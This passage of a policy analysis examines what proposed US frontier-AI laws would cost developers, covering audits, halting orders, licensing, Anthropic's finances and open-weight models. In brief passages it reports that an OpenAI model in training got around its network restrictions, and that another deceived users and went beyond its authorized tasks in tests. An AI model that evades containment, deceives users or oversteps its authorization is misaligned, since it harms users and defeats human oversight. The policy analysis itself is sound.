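The most detailed estimate comes from Europe. In December 2023 a think tank costed the strictest version of the EU's AI Act then under negotiation, as it would apply to general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) first estimated the investment needed to build a model, including chips, other hardware, a year of staff and energy. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, this came to about €2 billion. It then added up the extra work that the law would require:

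- internal evaluations by five additional staff for a little over five months, at San Francisco salaries, for about €644,000;
- external evaluations, for about €410,000;
- technical documentation and a system of quality management, for €360,000.

Compliance costs about €1.4 million in total, or 0.07% of the investment. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing, the share rises to 1.34% because the investment shrinks much faster than the cost of compliance.

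The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its method makes the percentage look small because the investment includes chips that a company can reuse for later models. Compliance would add about 3.4% to the €41 million of yearly staff costs. Five extra people also seem too few for today's models, which can act on their own for long periods. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, compliance would cost only €14 million, or 0.7% of the investment.

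*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that sound more alarming. Bringing some AI systems into line with the Act could cost up to €400,000, and affected projects could cost up to 17% more to develop. The percentage is a poor guide to the cost for frontier models, because much of the compliance work costs about the same for a small project as for a large one. A bill of €400,000 would be 17% of a €2.4 million project but only 0.02% of a €2 billion one.

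### Tests and audits

Prices for outside checks range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. According to NTIA's *Required evaluations*, the Chamber of Commerce told the federal government that an AI audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another group said the cost was modest compared with developing a system. At the high end, Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture comes to $200 million a year.

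In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, the research group METR used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to have an AI model read the agents' records, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This was a limited inquiry in which three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). A thorough investigation would have cost more, but fifty inquiries of this size would use only $20 million of computing.

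Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a cost between these extremes. Each top company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund for assessments. The article compares this with what companies typically pay auditors.

Prices vary so much partly because "audit" covers very different work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second needs more confidential information and looks at the company as a whole. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at the two highest levels. The July FRONTIER bill, whose verifiers see unredacted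 records and question staff, seems closest to the second. Audits would cost more if regulators later insisted on more certainty.

Companies also worry that auditors who examine a model's internal workings may see trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor can manage without such access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, their size and the number of queries they could make. More queries and larger networks helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure whether a model treats two groups differently. Access was decisive, however, in catching a developer that had swapped in false answers. A company can therefore sometimes protect its secrets by paying for more testing, but not when the auditor needs to know whether the company is cheating.

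The cost could also rise if there are too few auditors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act to a system of bridge inspections in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. The bill requires a yearly federal study of whether there are enough auditors. A shortage would do the most damage under MONITOR, because it would delay releases.

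### What developers already do

Developers already bear part of this cost, because the Accord, state laws and European law cover some of the same work. The EU requires companies with the most capable models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The EU AI Act Newsletter explains that European officials can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for refusing requests for information or evaluation. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

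The companies' own safety policies can cost more than any of these rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the security work had caused "great cost and delays". It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

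OpenAI also began using AI systems to monitor its models during training and testing. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, and OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a developer spent $10 billion a year running its models and monitored a quarter of that activity, the monitoring would cost $500 million a year, many times the likely cost of paperwork. If the federal standards under the SAFE AI Act required such monitoring everywhere, OpenAI's costs would change little, but a company that had never done it might face a large new expense.

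On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company again halted training and testing of its most powerful models while it added precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Eight days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In tests it had deceived users more often than its predecessor and had gone beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there was always "a trade-off" in safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). No regulator had ordered the company to hold the model back. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's requirements slow releases but said they let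 it move forward with more confidence.

OpenAI has thus accepted several delays in half a year of the kind that a licensing law might cause. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that delays its own model can choose when to end the delay, while one waiting for a license can't. But a law like MONITOR would cause no extra loss for a model that its developer would have shelved anyway.

### What Anthropic can afford

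Anthropic gets almost all its income from frontier models, and its filings for a stock market listing detail what it earns and owes. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

Its net losses look much worse, at more than $80 billion for the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of that came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar financing, which grow when the company becomes more valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that the company has spent very little of the money it has raised. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

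By September 30 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, far more than its savings and more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. One set of agreements, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of current annual revenue.

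Anthropic must pay for much of this computing even if it doesn't use it, but most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. The company warns that it could run short of cash and face a higher risk of default if it grows more slowly than it expects, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### A worked example

This example uses assumed figures to show the scale of each cost. Suppose compliance staff, tests and audits cost a developer $50 million a year. At AVERI's rate, that would pay for more than 100 specialists.

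A cost of $50 million would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the threshold in the June House draft and the three state laws. That could easily turn a profit into a loss. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, about Anthropic's third-quarter rate, it would be 0.07%. Even a cost of $200 million, the price of the Accenture contract, would be only 0.3% of the larger company's revenue.

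If the law delayed a new model by 30 days, and the company expected that model to add $6 billion a year in revenue, the delay would defer about $0.5 billion, ten times the yearly cost of staff and audits. A 90-day delay would defer about $1.5 billion. Trump's voluntary program of June 2026 allows reviews of up to 30 days, and an earlier draft allowed up to 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

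If the model's successor is also a month late, the model has as long on the market as planned, and the company just receives that money later. But if a rival's better model arrives on schedule, the company loses the month's sales for good. Because it would still be paying for most of its computing, much of the missing revenue would reduce its operating result. A loss of $0.5 billion would nearly double Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss, but would use up less than half a percent of the company's cash and short-term investments.

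### Long or repeated delays

Trump's prediction becomes more plausible when delays accumulate. If Anthropic had been three months behind its actual growth path, its third-quarter revenue would have been $5.4 billion lower, equal to its second-quarter revenue, while its fixed bills stayed the same. This somewhat overstates the effect of late models, since some of the growth would have come from selling existing models to more customers.

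How far a series of reviews would set a company back depends on what it can do while it waits. Suppose it releases three models in a year and the government takes 30 days to review each. If the company can train the next model during each review, it stays about 30 days behind. If each review also delays the next model, it ends the year 90 days behind.

MONITOR would probably cause the milder kind of delay, because it seems to require approval only for release. The SAFE AI draft could cause the worse kind, because it would require tests before internal use, and engineers increasingly rely on their newest model to build the next one.

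A firm deadline for the regulator would protect developers more than a modest cut in their paperwork. Developers can prepare for a delay of known length by applying earlier or changing their training schedule, but they can't plan around an agency that takes two weeks to review one model and eight months to review the next.

A delay also does a developer less harm when a law makes every American competitor wait equally long. It is harder for one developer to wait alone, and in February Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

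### Liability without a limit

No one has published a cost estimate for the SAFE AI draft's liability rule, and a useful one would be hard to make without knowing how often AI agents will harm outsiders. A large developer could probably afford small accidents. If its agents carried out 10 billion tasks a year and one task in a million did $10,000 of damage to an outsider, the company would owe $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of its revenue if that revenue were $68 billion.

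Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident from its savings, but not for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears a swarm of agents could cause. If the final law did not cap liability, a catastrophe of that size could bankrupt the company.

Insurance may not help much. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. If insurers do exclude these risks, a developer might have to keep large reserves of its own or accept whatever audits a specialist insurer demands.

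This could bankrupt a developer, but the law would be only part of the cause. The accident would have to happen first, and a careless developer could face huge negligence suits even without the new rule. A cap on damages would protect the developer from bankruptcy but would leave victims of the worst accidents only partly compensated.

### Limits on growth

The most serious threat to a company like Anthropic is the SAFE AI draft's proposal to let CAISI limit how fast models improve. Anthropic's prospectus says that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. According to thezvi, the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI faster, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. CAISI could in effect ban the fully automated version of that plan.

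If a strict limit stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing beyond $68 billion a year, and its commitments fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year for computing and infrastructure. That is about $22 billion more than its revenue, before it paid any staff. Its savings could cover the gap for six years at most, and probably for much less, because the company has other costs and the expensive SpaceX agreements end in 2029, so those payments fall due sooner than this estimate assumes. Lenders would notice the gap long before the money ran out and would surely charge more for new loans. Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one step below investment grade.

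This scenario depends on a much harsher limit than the draft requires. CAISI would not have to set any limit, and a limit on capabilities would not stop a company from selling its existing models to new customers. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would pass $90 billion a year within three months, and most of the draft's measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law. By then, though, the company may have signed even larger contracts.

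The same commitments would be dangerous even without a new law. The prospectus warns that a training run may fail after weeks or months of work, and a better model from a rival could slow Anthropic's growth as much as a regulator could. The main difference with a strict growth limit is that the company could not overcome it by doing better work. Yet Amodei, who knows what his company owes, has asked for industry-wide limits on the speed of development.

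## Could a power to block models ruin a company?

A halting order or a refused license can stop a developer from selling its main product, however much the developer has spent on compliance. A single order of the length the July FRONTIER bill allows would hurt a large developer but probably not ruin it. A long series of orders could ruin a company that depends on one family of models. But the government has already stopped models without any such law, so the bills should be compared with the powers officials use now.

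### How a halting order would work

The July bill has the most detailed procedure. Suppose the Commerce Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on March 1. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, events could run as follows:

1. The company has until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
2. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, so by April 10 at the latest.
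3. The provisional order expires on April 15, or a week after the hearing decision if that is earlier.
4. Before it expires, the Secretary may issue a final order. If that happens on April 15, the final order lasts until July 14.
5. The Secretary may renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time on the facts as they then stand.

A provisional order rests on a preliminary determination and needs little evidence. A final order needs a written statement of the facts and reasons. It also needs a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for making one, but the Secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would presumably know more about the technology, but does not have to follow the Under Secretary's advice.

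At the hearing, the Secretary has to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, also decides the outcome, which weakens this protection.

A company that loses can appeal to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then to the appeals court there. The district court must set a timetable within ten days, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it. The judge may overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Under that standard, judges normally ask whether the official weighed the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and they don't substitute their own view of the danger for the official's.

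Under the bill, no court can review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it, unless the claim is that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company claiming that the Secretary was punishing it for its political views might not fit this exception, because it would be challenging one order rather than the law. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway. But under the bill's literal wording, the company could have to wait up to 45 days for review.

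Other provisions help the company. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days if the company asks for it to be lifted. Congress gets a copy of the order within three days. If a provisional order lapses, the Secretary cannot issue another for the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

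### What an order would cost

If a company had $68 billion in annual revenue, about Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and earned half of it from its best model, a 45-day order blocking the whole model would cost it about $4.2 billion in sales. A 90-day final order after that would bring the total loss to $12.6 billion, less than a tenth of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. If the final order were renewed three times, the model would be off the market for 405 days in total and the loss would approach $38 billion.

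Some customers would switch to the company's older models, reducing the loss, but others would go to a rival and stay there, increasing it. The company would still have to pay its computing bills, and one with commitments as large as Anthropic's might have trouble borrowing long before the fourth order expired.

The July bill also makes an order hard to escape. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order covers any modified version of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so an order could delay the next model too. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and helps the developer break it, which would probably include a cloud company that resells the model.

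On the other hand, the Secretary can block only one kind of use. If a model gave dangerous help with viruses, an order that barred unverified customers from using it for advanced biology might cost the developer very little.

### How a refused license differs

A halting order requires the government to act and to keep justifying itself every few months. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the company has to get the government's approval first, and a refusal can keep the model off the market indefinitely. The SAFE AI draft falls between the two. Its emergency orders are for a serious and immediate danger, but it also sets a lower bar than FRONTIER does, because the Commerce Secretary could block a release that merely seemed unacceptably dangerous, according to Hashim and colleagues.

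Under general administrative law, a company can ask a court to overturn an arbitrary refusal, or to order an agency to stop delaying and decide. But the court will usually send the question back to the agency rather than approve the product itself, so a company could win its case and still be unable to sell its product.

An agency's staffing therefore matters as much as its legal powers. Commenting on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that testing before release depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. The blueprint would let a company release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through, whereas under a strict license it would hold back safe ones. The institute also suggested that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could test the models itself,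 perhaps faster than a new industry of private assessors could.

One proposal would license the company as well as its models. In October Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework that would require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that chartered companies could not take part in search or social media, which would presumably force Google and Meta to split up or leave AI.

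Trump's phrase "out of business" describes a refused charter quite accurately. Congress could shut down a company by not voting on its charter, even if all the company's models were safe. But Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

### Anthropic's own draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, and the company confirmed it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The disaster would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

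The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the district court in Washington for an order to halt a model's development, release or internal use. No other federal agency or official could halt these activities. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger.

Anthropic says the draft reflects its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic 2026). The framework offered lawmakers a range of options, and the draft seems to select cautiously from them. For example, the framework would let an agency act when an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even if it was not imminent. The agency could also act when a developer skipped a required report or gave its evaluator too little time or access. It could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models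 already in use.

| | July FRONTIER bill | Anthropic's draft, as reported | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An agency or a court |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Nearly the same | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a breach of the testing and reporting duties |
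| Causes | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse |

Critics consider the bar for blocking a model too high. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the draft lax and objects that the laboratories could pay their own evaluators, though the draft forbids tying the pay to the results. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic, which proposed these high thresholds, is a company the law would regulate. Truthout also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who doubts that rules will work unless they change companies'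 incentives to test for problems and fix them. She said this months before the draft became public, so she was criticizing weak rules in general.

The figures are not unusual, since the July FRONTIER bill uses the same ones and had sponsors from both parties. They also refer to possible damage, so officials would not have to wait for 50 people to die. The word "imminent" is the bigger obstacle. In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about a swarm of agents six to twelve months in the future. A judge could reasonably find that a danger six months away is not imminent, and Anthropic's draft would then not let the government act on his warning.

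On November 30 Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would let the government block models it deemed unsafe after independent testing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also raised the possibility of making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He wrote that Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so the company evidently expects to survive a delay of that length.

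### What the government has done without a new law

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of restrictions under U.S. export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day, The News International reports. Business Standard's account of this temporary ban, mentioned earlier, referred to only one model.

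The suspension shows how quickly the government can stop a product under an old law, and it gives some idea of the financial effect. All but its last few hours fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic still made an operating profit. Anthropic's revenue then grew by 47% in the third quarter. The company may well have lost sales in June, but the suspension lasted less than three weeks and did no lasting damage visible in its accounts.

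Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of defense work.

Two courts then reached different results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).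 The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, and a company that overturns one designation may still face the other. Both came in the third quarter, so Anthropic's growth continued during the dispute. Nobody can tell from the total how much defense business it lost or how many contractors avoided it as a precaution. A company that sold mainly to the military could have failed.

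**Informal approval.** *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April. Officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks began to take them seriously, and the June order on voluntary 30-day reviews followed.

The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that the order only asks some companies to take part, but Hashim and colleagues see the administration's current practice as effectively licensing. A company that refuses a review breaks no statute, but it annoys officials who have already used export controls against a competitor. The visible effect on developers is delay, and because officials issue no formal refusal, a company has little to appeal.

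### Could officials punish a company they dislike?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials can use this kind of discretion against firms they dislike. The warning is hard to dismiss because, in the supply-chain dispute, a court found that the government had retaliated against an AI developer for the company's statements. People who would trust the current Commerce Secretary with the power to halt a model may not trust the other party's appointee with it.

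An official may be able to pressure a company without issuing an order. If a company plans to release a model in May and knows a regulator could delay it until August, a hint may be enough to make the company change its model's answers about an election or drop its objections to a military contract. Outsiders would see only a successful release. If the government also took the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic that Trump has suggested, it would be deciding whether to block rivals of companies it partly owned.

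The July bill only partly guards against this. The Commerce Secretary answers to the president and appoints the Under Secretary who is supposed to provide expert advice. The section on halting orders does not expressly require the Secretary to treat companies alike, although a court might overturn an order that singled one out for no good reason. Anthropic's framework offers better protection. It proposes that an agency hold equally capable models to the same standards and be barred from favoring or penalizing a developer on unrelated grounds. It also suggests limiting the agency to listed violations, so that it could not act on its own opinion of the risk.

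Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge, which would protect companies even more because federal judges have life tenure and the president cannot fire them. It would also make emergencies harder to handle, because a judge can issue a temporary order within hours only if the Commerce Department already has evidence to present, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

### Would a statute restrain the government?

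Trump warned in the TIME interview about what officials could do with a new law, but his administration showed in June it could stop a developer's models without one. Supporters of a law can reply that criteria, time limits and appeals would restrain a power officials already have.

FRONTIER goes some way toward this. Its limit on federal officials would bind even the president. A restriction imposed without following the bill's procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

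But the rule applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials who restricted a model under export controls could say they were keeping technology from a foreign rival, and the company would have to prove that the real reason was different. Even if the bill had applied in June, the Secretary could have suspended the models for the same 18 days under a provisional order, before any court could review the facts. Anthropic would have gained written reasons, notice to Congress and usually a chance to fix the problem first.

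The bill would not have prevented the supply-chain designation, which restricted who could buy from Anthropic and did not rest on catastrophic risk. It would also do little about private pressure, because a company that agrees to a delay to stay on good terms with the White House is unlikely to challenge the delay in court. The June House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would at least order a study of such informal pressure on AI firms, known as "jawboning", Hendrix reported.

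Anthropic's draft appears to close more of the gap, because it reportedly bars other agencies from halting models whatever reason they give. Congress could put the same rule into FRONTIER. It would then need an exception for genuine export cases, such as the sale of a model to a hostile army, worded tightly enough that officials could not use it to shut off a model at home.

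## Would the rules drive out start-ups and open-weight developers?

Most AI start-ups would have no duties under the July FRONTIER bill, because they never train a model big enough for it to cover. Newcomers that spend heavily on a frontier model before they earn much have more reason to worry, as do developers that publish their models' weights. A licensing or liability law would threaten both far more than FRONTIER would.

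### Whom the thresholds exempt

A rule that costs every company about the same amount burdens the smallest most. For example, $50 million a year would hardly show in Anthropic's accounts but would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. The usual remedy is to apply the rule only to companies above a threshold. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July bill, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill applied only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The June draft would have covered firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix.

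Most exempt developers would be exempt because they fall below the computing threshold. Renting 10,000 chips for 116 days, enough in theory to reach 10²⁶ operations, would cost about $56 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. In practice, chips deliver less than half their rated speed, so one training run would cost well over $100 million. That cost will fall as chips improve, and more start-ups will then cross the threshold. The House text requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider raising them. The Under Secretary cannot lower them, so only Congress could extend the duties to smaller companies.

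| Company | Duties under the July FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|
| Rents another company's model for its product | None |
| Trains its own model below 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, with little revenue | A report on each new model, and incident reports |
| The same company after it passes $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also a safety plan, a yearly audit, risk summaries and registration |
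| Passes $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also a licensed verifier |

Saxena reported that companies that use only other platforms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements. The July text in fact gives them no routine duties.

The third row covers more companies than it did in June. The June draft exempted even frontier developers with $50 million or less in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, whereas the July bill covers any company that trains a large enough model. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales would therefore have to report incidents. But it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the higher tiers also require revenue.

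The maximum fine does not depend on a company's size, so a start-up that failed to publish a report could owe up to $1 million a day, just as Google could. A court might well impose much less, but fines based on a percentage of revenue, as in European law, would be fairer to small developers.

Hashim and colleagues mention no revenue test for the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI draft. If neither has one, MONITOR's licensing could be the more serious problem for a newcomer. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and is waiting to sell its only model would spend $40 million of its investors' money during a 60-day review, while Google could keep earning money from advertising.

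Representative Jayapal's charter framework would deliberately cover smaller firms. According to Broadband Breakfast, AI companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority funded by charter fees. Companies would have to give board seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and their executives would have to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. A five-person start-up could struggle to meet these requirements if it counted as an "AI company", a term the framework doesn't define.

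### Growing past a threshold

Thresholds can discourage firms from growing. Several French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size.

The FRONTIER thresholds seem less likely to have this effect. Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years, and its revenue for those years passes $50 million in June 2030. The thresholds apply on the first day of each month, so the laboratory becomes a large developer on July 1. It then has until September 29 to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor and register.

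If the company needed ten compliance staff at AVERI's rate of about $460,000 each, and an audit cost $2 million, it would pay $6.6 million a year. That is about 40% of its average annual revenue, but less than 2% of the $400 million a year it spends on AI. Because the company relies on investors' money, its spending is a better guide than its revenue to whether it could afford the rules. Few investors would put in $1.2 billion and then give up the company's growth to save $6.6 million a year.

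Ninety days is a short time to find an auditor, especially if the biggest developers have already hired the good ones. The bill makes this easier by letting large developers use any competent, independent auditor. It requires a government-licensed verifier only in the top tier.

Start-ups would have more reason to avoid a license. If one were required above a fixed amount of computing, a start-up could save months by staying just below that amount, and some probably would. That need not be bad for safety if smaller models are less dangerous, but it would protect the largest developers from competition at the top of the market.

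A big company cannot avoid the higher tiers by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary, because the bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliates under common control. A start-up with a minority investor such as Google would normally still count as a separate company.

### Building on another company's model

Many small firms take an existing open-weight model and fine-tune it, for instance to read medical records. The FRONTIER Act's wording leaves unclear whether these firms would count as frontier developers, because it adds the computing for "the original training run" to that for later fine-tuning. Under one reading, a start-up that makes a small change to a model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer, although its own computing cost only a few thousand dollars. The more sensible reading counts only the start-up's own computing, since the text refers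 to modifications "the developer applies".

On the first reading, the start-up would have to publish a report on its version and report incidents. Those duties are bearable, but many firms might not know they had them. California's vetoed 2024 bill addressed this problem by treating a company that fine-tuned a covered model as a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Congress could add either rule to a bill in one sentence.

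Start-ups that rent a model face a different danger, because they would lose access to it, along with its other users, if the Commerce Secretary suspended it. The bill offers the hearing to the developer but gives its customers no equivalent right. A start-up can reduce the risk by arranging in advance to switch to another supplier, which also protects it against ordinary outages. The Secretary could help by restricting only the dangerous use, as the bill allows.

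### Why open-weight models are a special case

A company that sells access to a model runs it on computers the company controls, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or switch the model off. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on a private machine and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot see those copies or recall them.

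An open-weight developer can meet duties that apply before release, such as testing, publishing a report or obtaining a license, but it may be unable to meet later duties to monitor the model or shut it down.

The July FRONTIER bill has no exemption for open weights, but open-weight developers could feasibly meet most of its duties. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, and a company that releases the weights of a previously closed model must publish a new report. The bill requires cybersecurity only for "nonpublic" weights. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after they learn of it, so they need not track every copy. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help.

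A halting order would work badly against weights already in circulation. It would stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it would probably not bind a start-up that had already downloaded the weights and was acting on its own. The Secretary could issue an order against the start-up only if it counted as a frontier developer, and it is uncertain whether fine-tuning the model would make it one.

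Many open-weight models may fall below the computing threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024, took about 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, took about a tenth as many. Newer models use more, so these figures are not a guide to the next few years.

The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement would conflict directly with open-weight release, because a company cannot shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the Act's $500 million revenue test would exempt most publishers of free weights. A cloud company that earned that much from an open model could still switch off its own copies. California's legislators faced the same problem in 2024 and limited their shutdown requirement to models in the developer's control.

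The SAFE AI draft's liability rule could do more harm to open release than any of these. Suppose a stranger removes a model's safeguards and the altered copy breaks into a bank without anyone asking it to. If the original developer had to pay, it would face unlimited liability for a product it had given away, and a prudent company would stop publishing weights. If only the person who altered or ran the copy had to pay, open release could continue, but that person might have no money to compensate the bank.

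### The August exemption and its supporters

The Trump administration has so far left open-weight models out of its own testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that the administration's voluntary framework applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. It does not define "state-of-the-art", but sources told Axios that it would probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems. The next day, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models.

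The exemption spares developers a 30-day review during which their own staff would have limited access to the model. It is backward on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for open models, which can't be recalled. A better argument for the exemption is that open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models, where officials can find them. That argument weakens if the gap narrows. In any case, a voluntary American review would do little about weights published in China.

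Meta was for years the best-known American defender of open release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models were good for developers, Meta and safety. The company opposed California's bill that year partly because it might discourage open models. By July 2025, before Congress had imposed any federal duty, Meta had become less enthusiastic, and Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

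Nvidia still supports open models. It publishes its own, called Nemotron, and Huang described open innovation as the foundation of AI progress when he announced a new version in December 2025. Open models also help Nvidia's business, because a free model still needs chips to run on.

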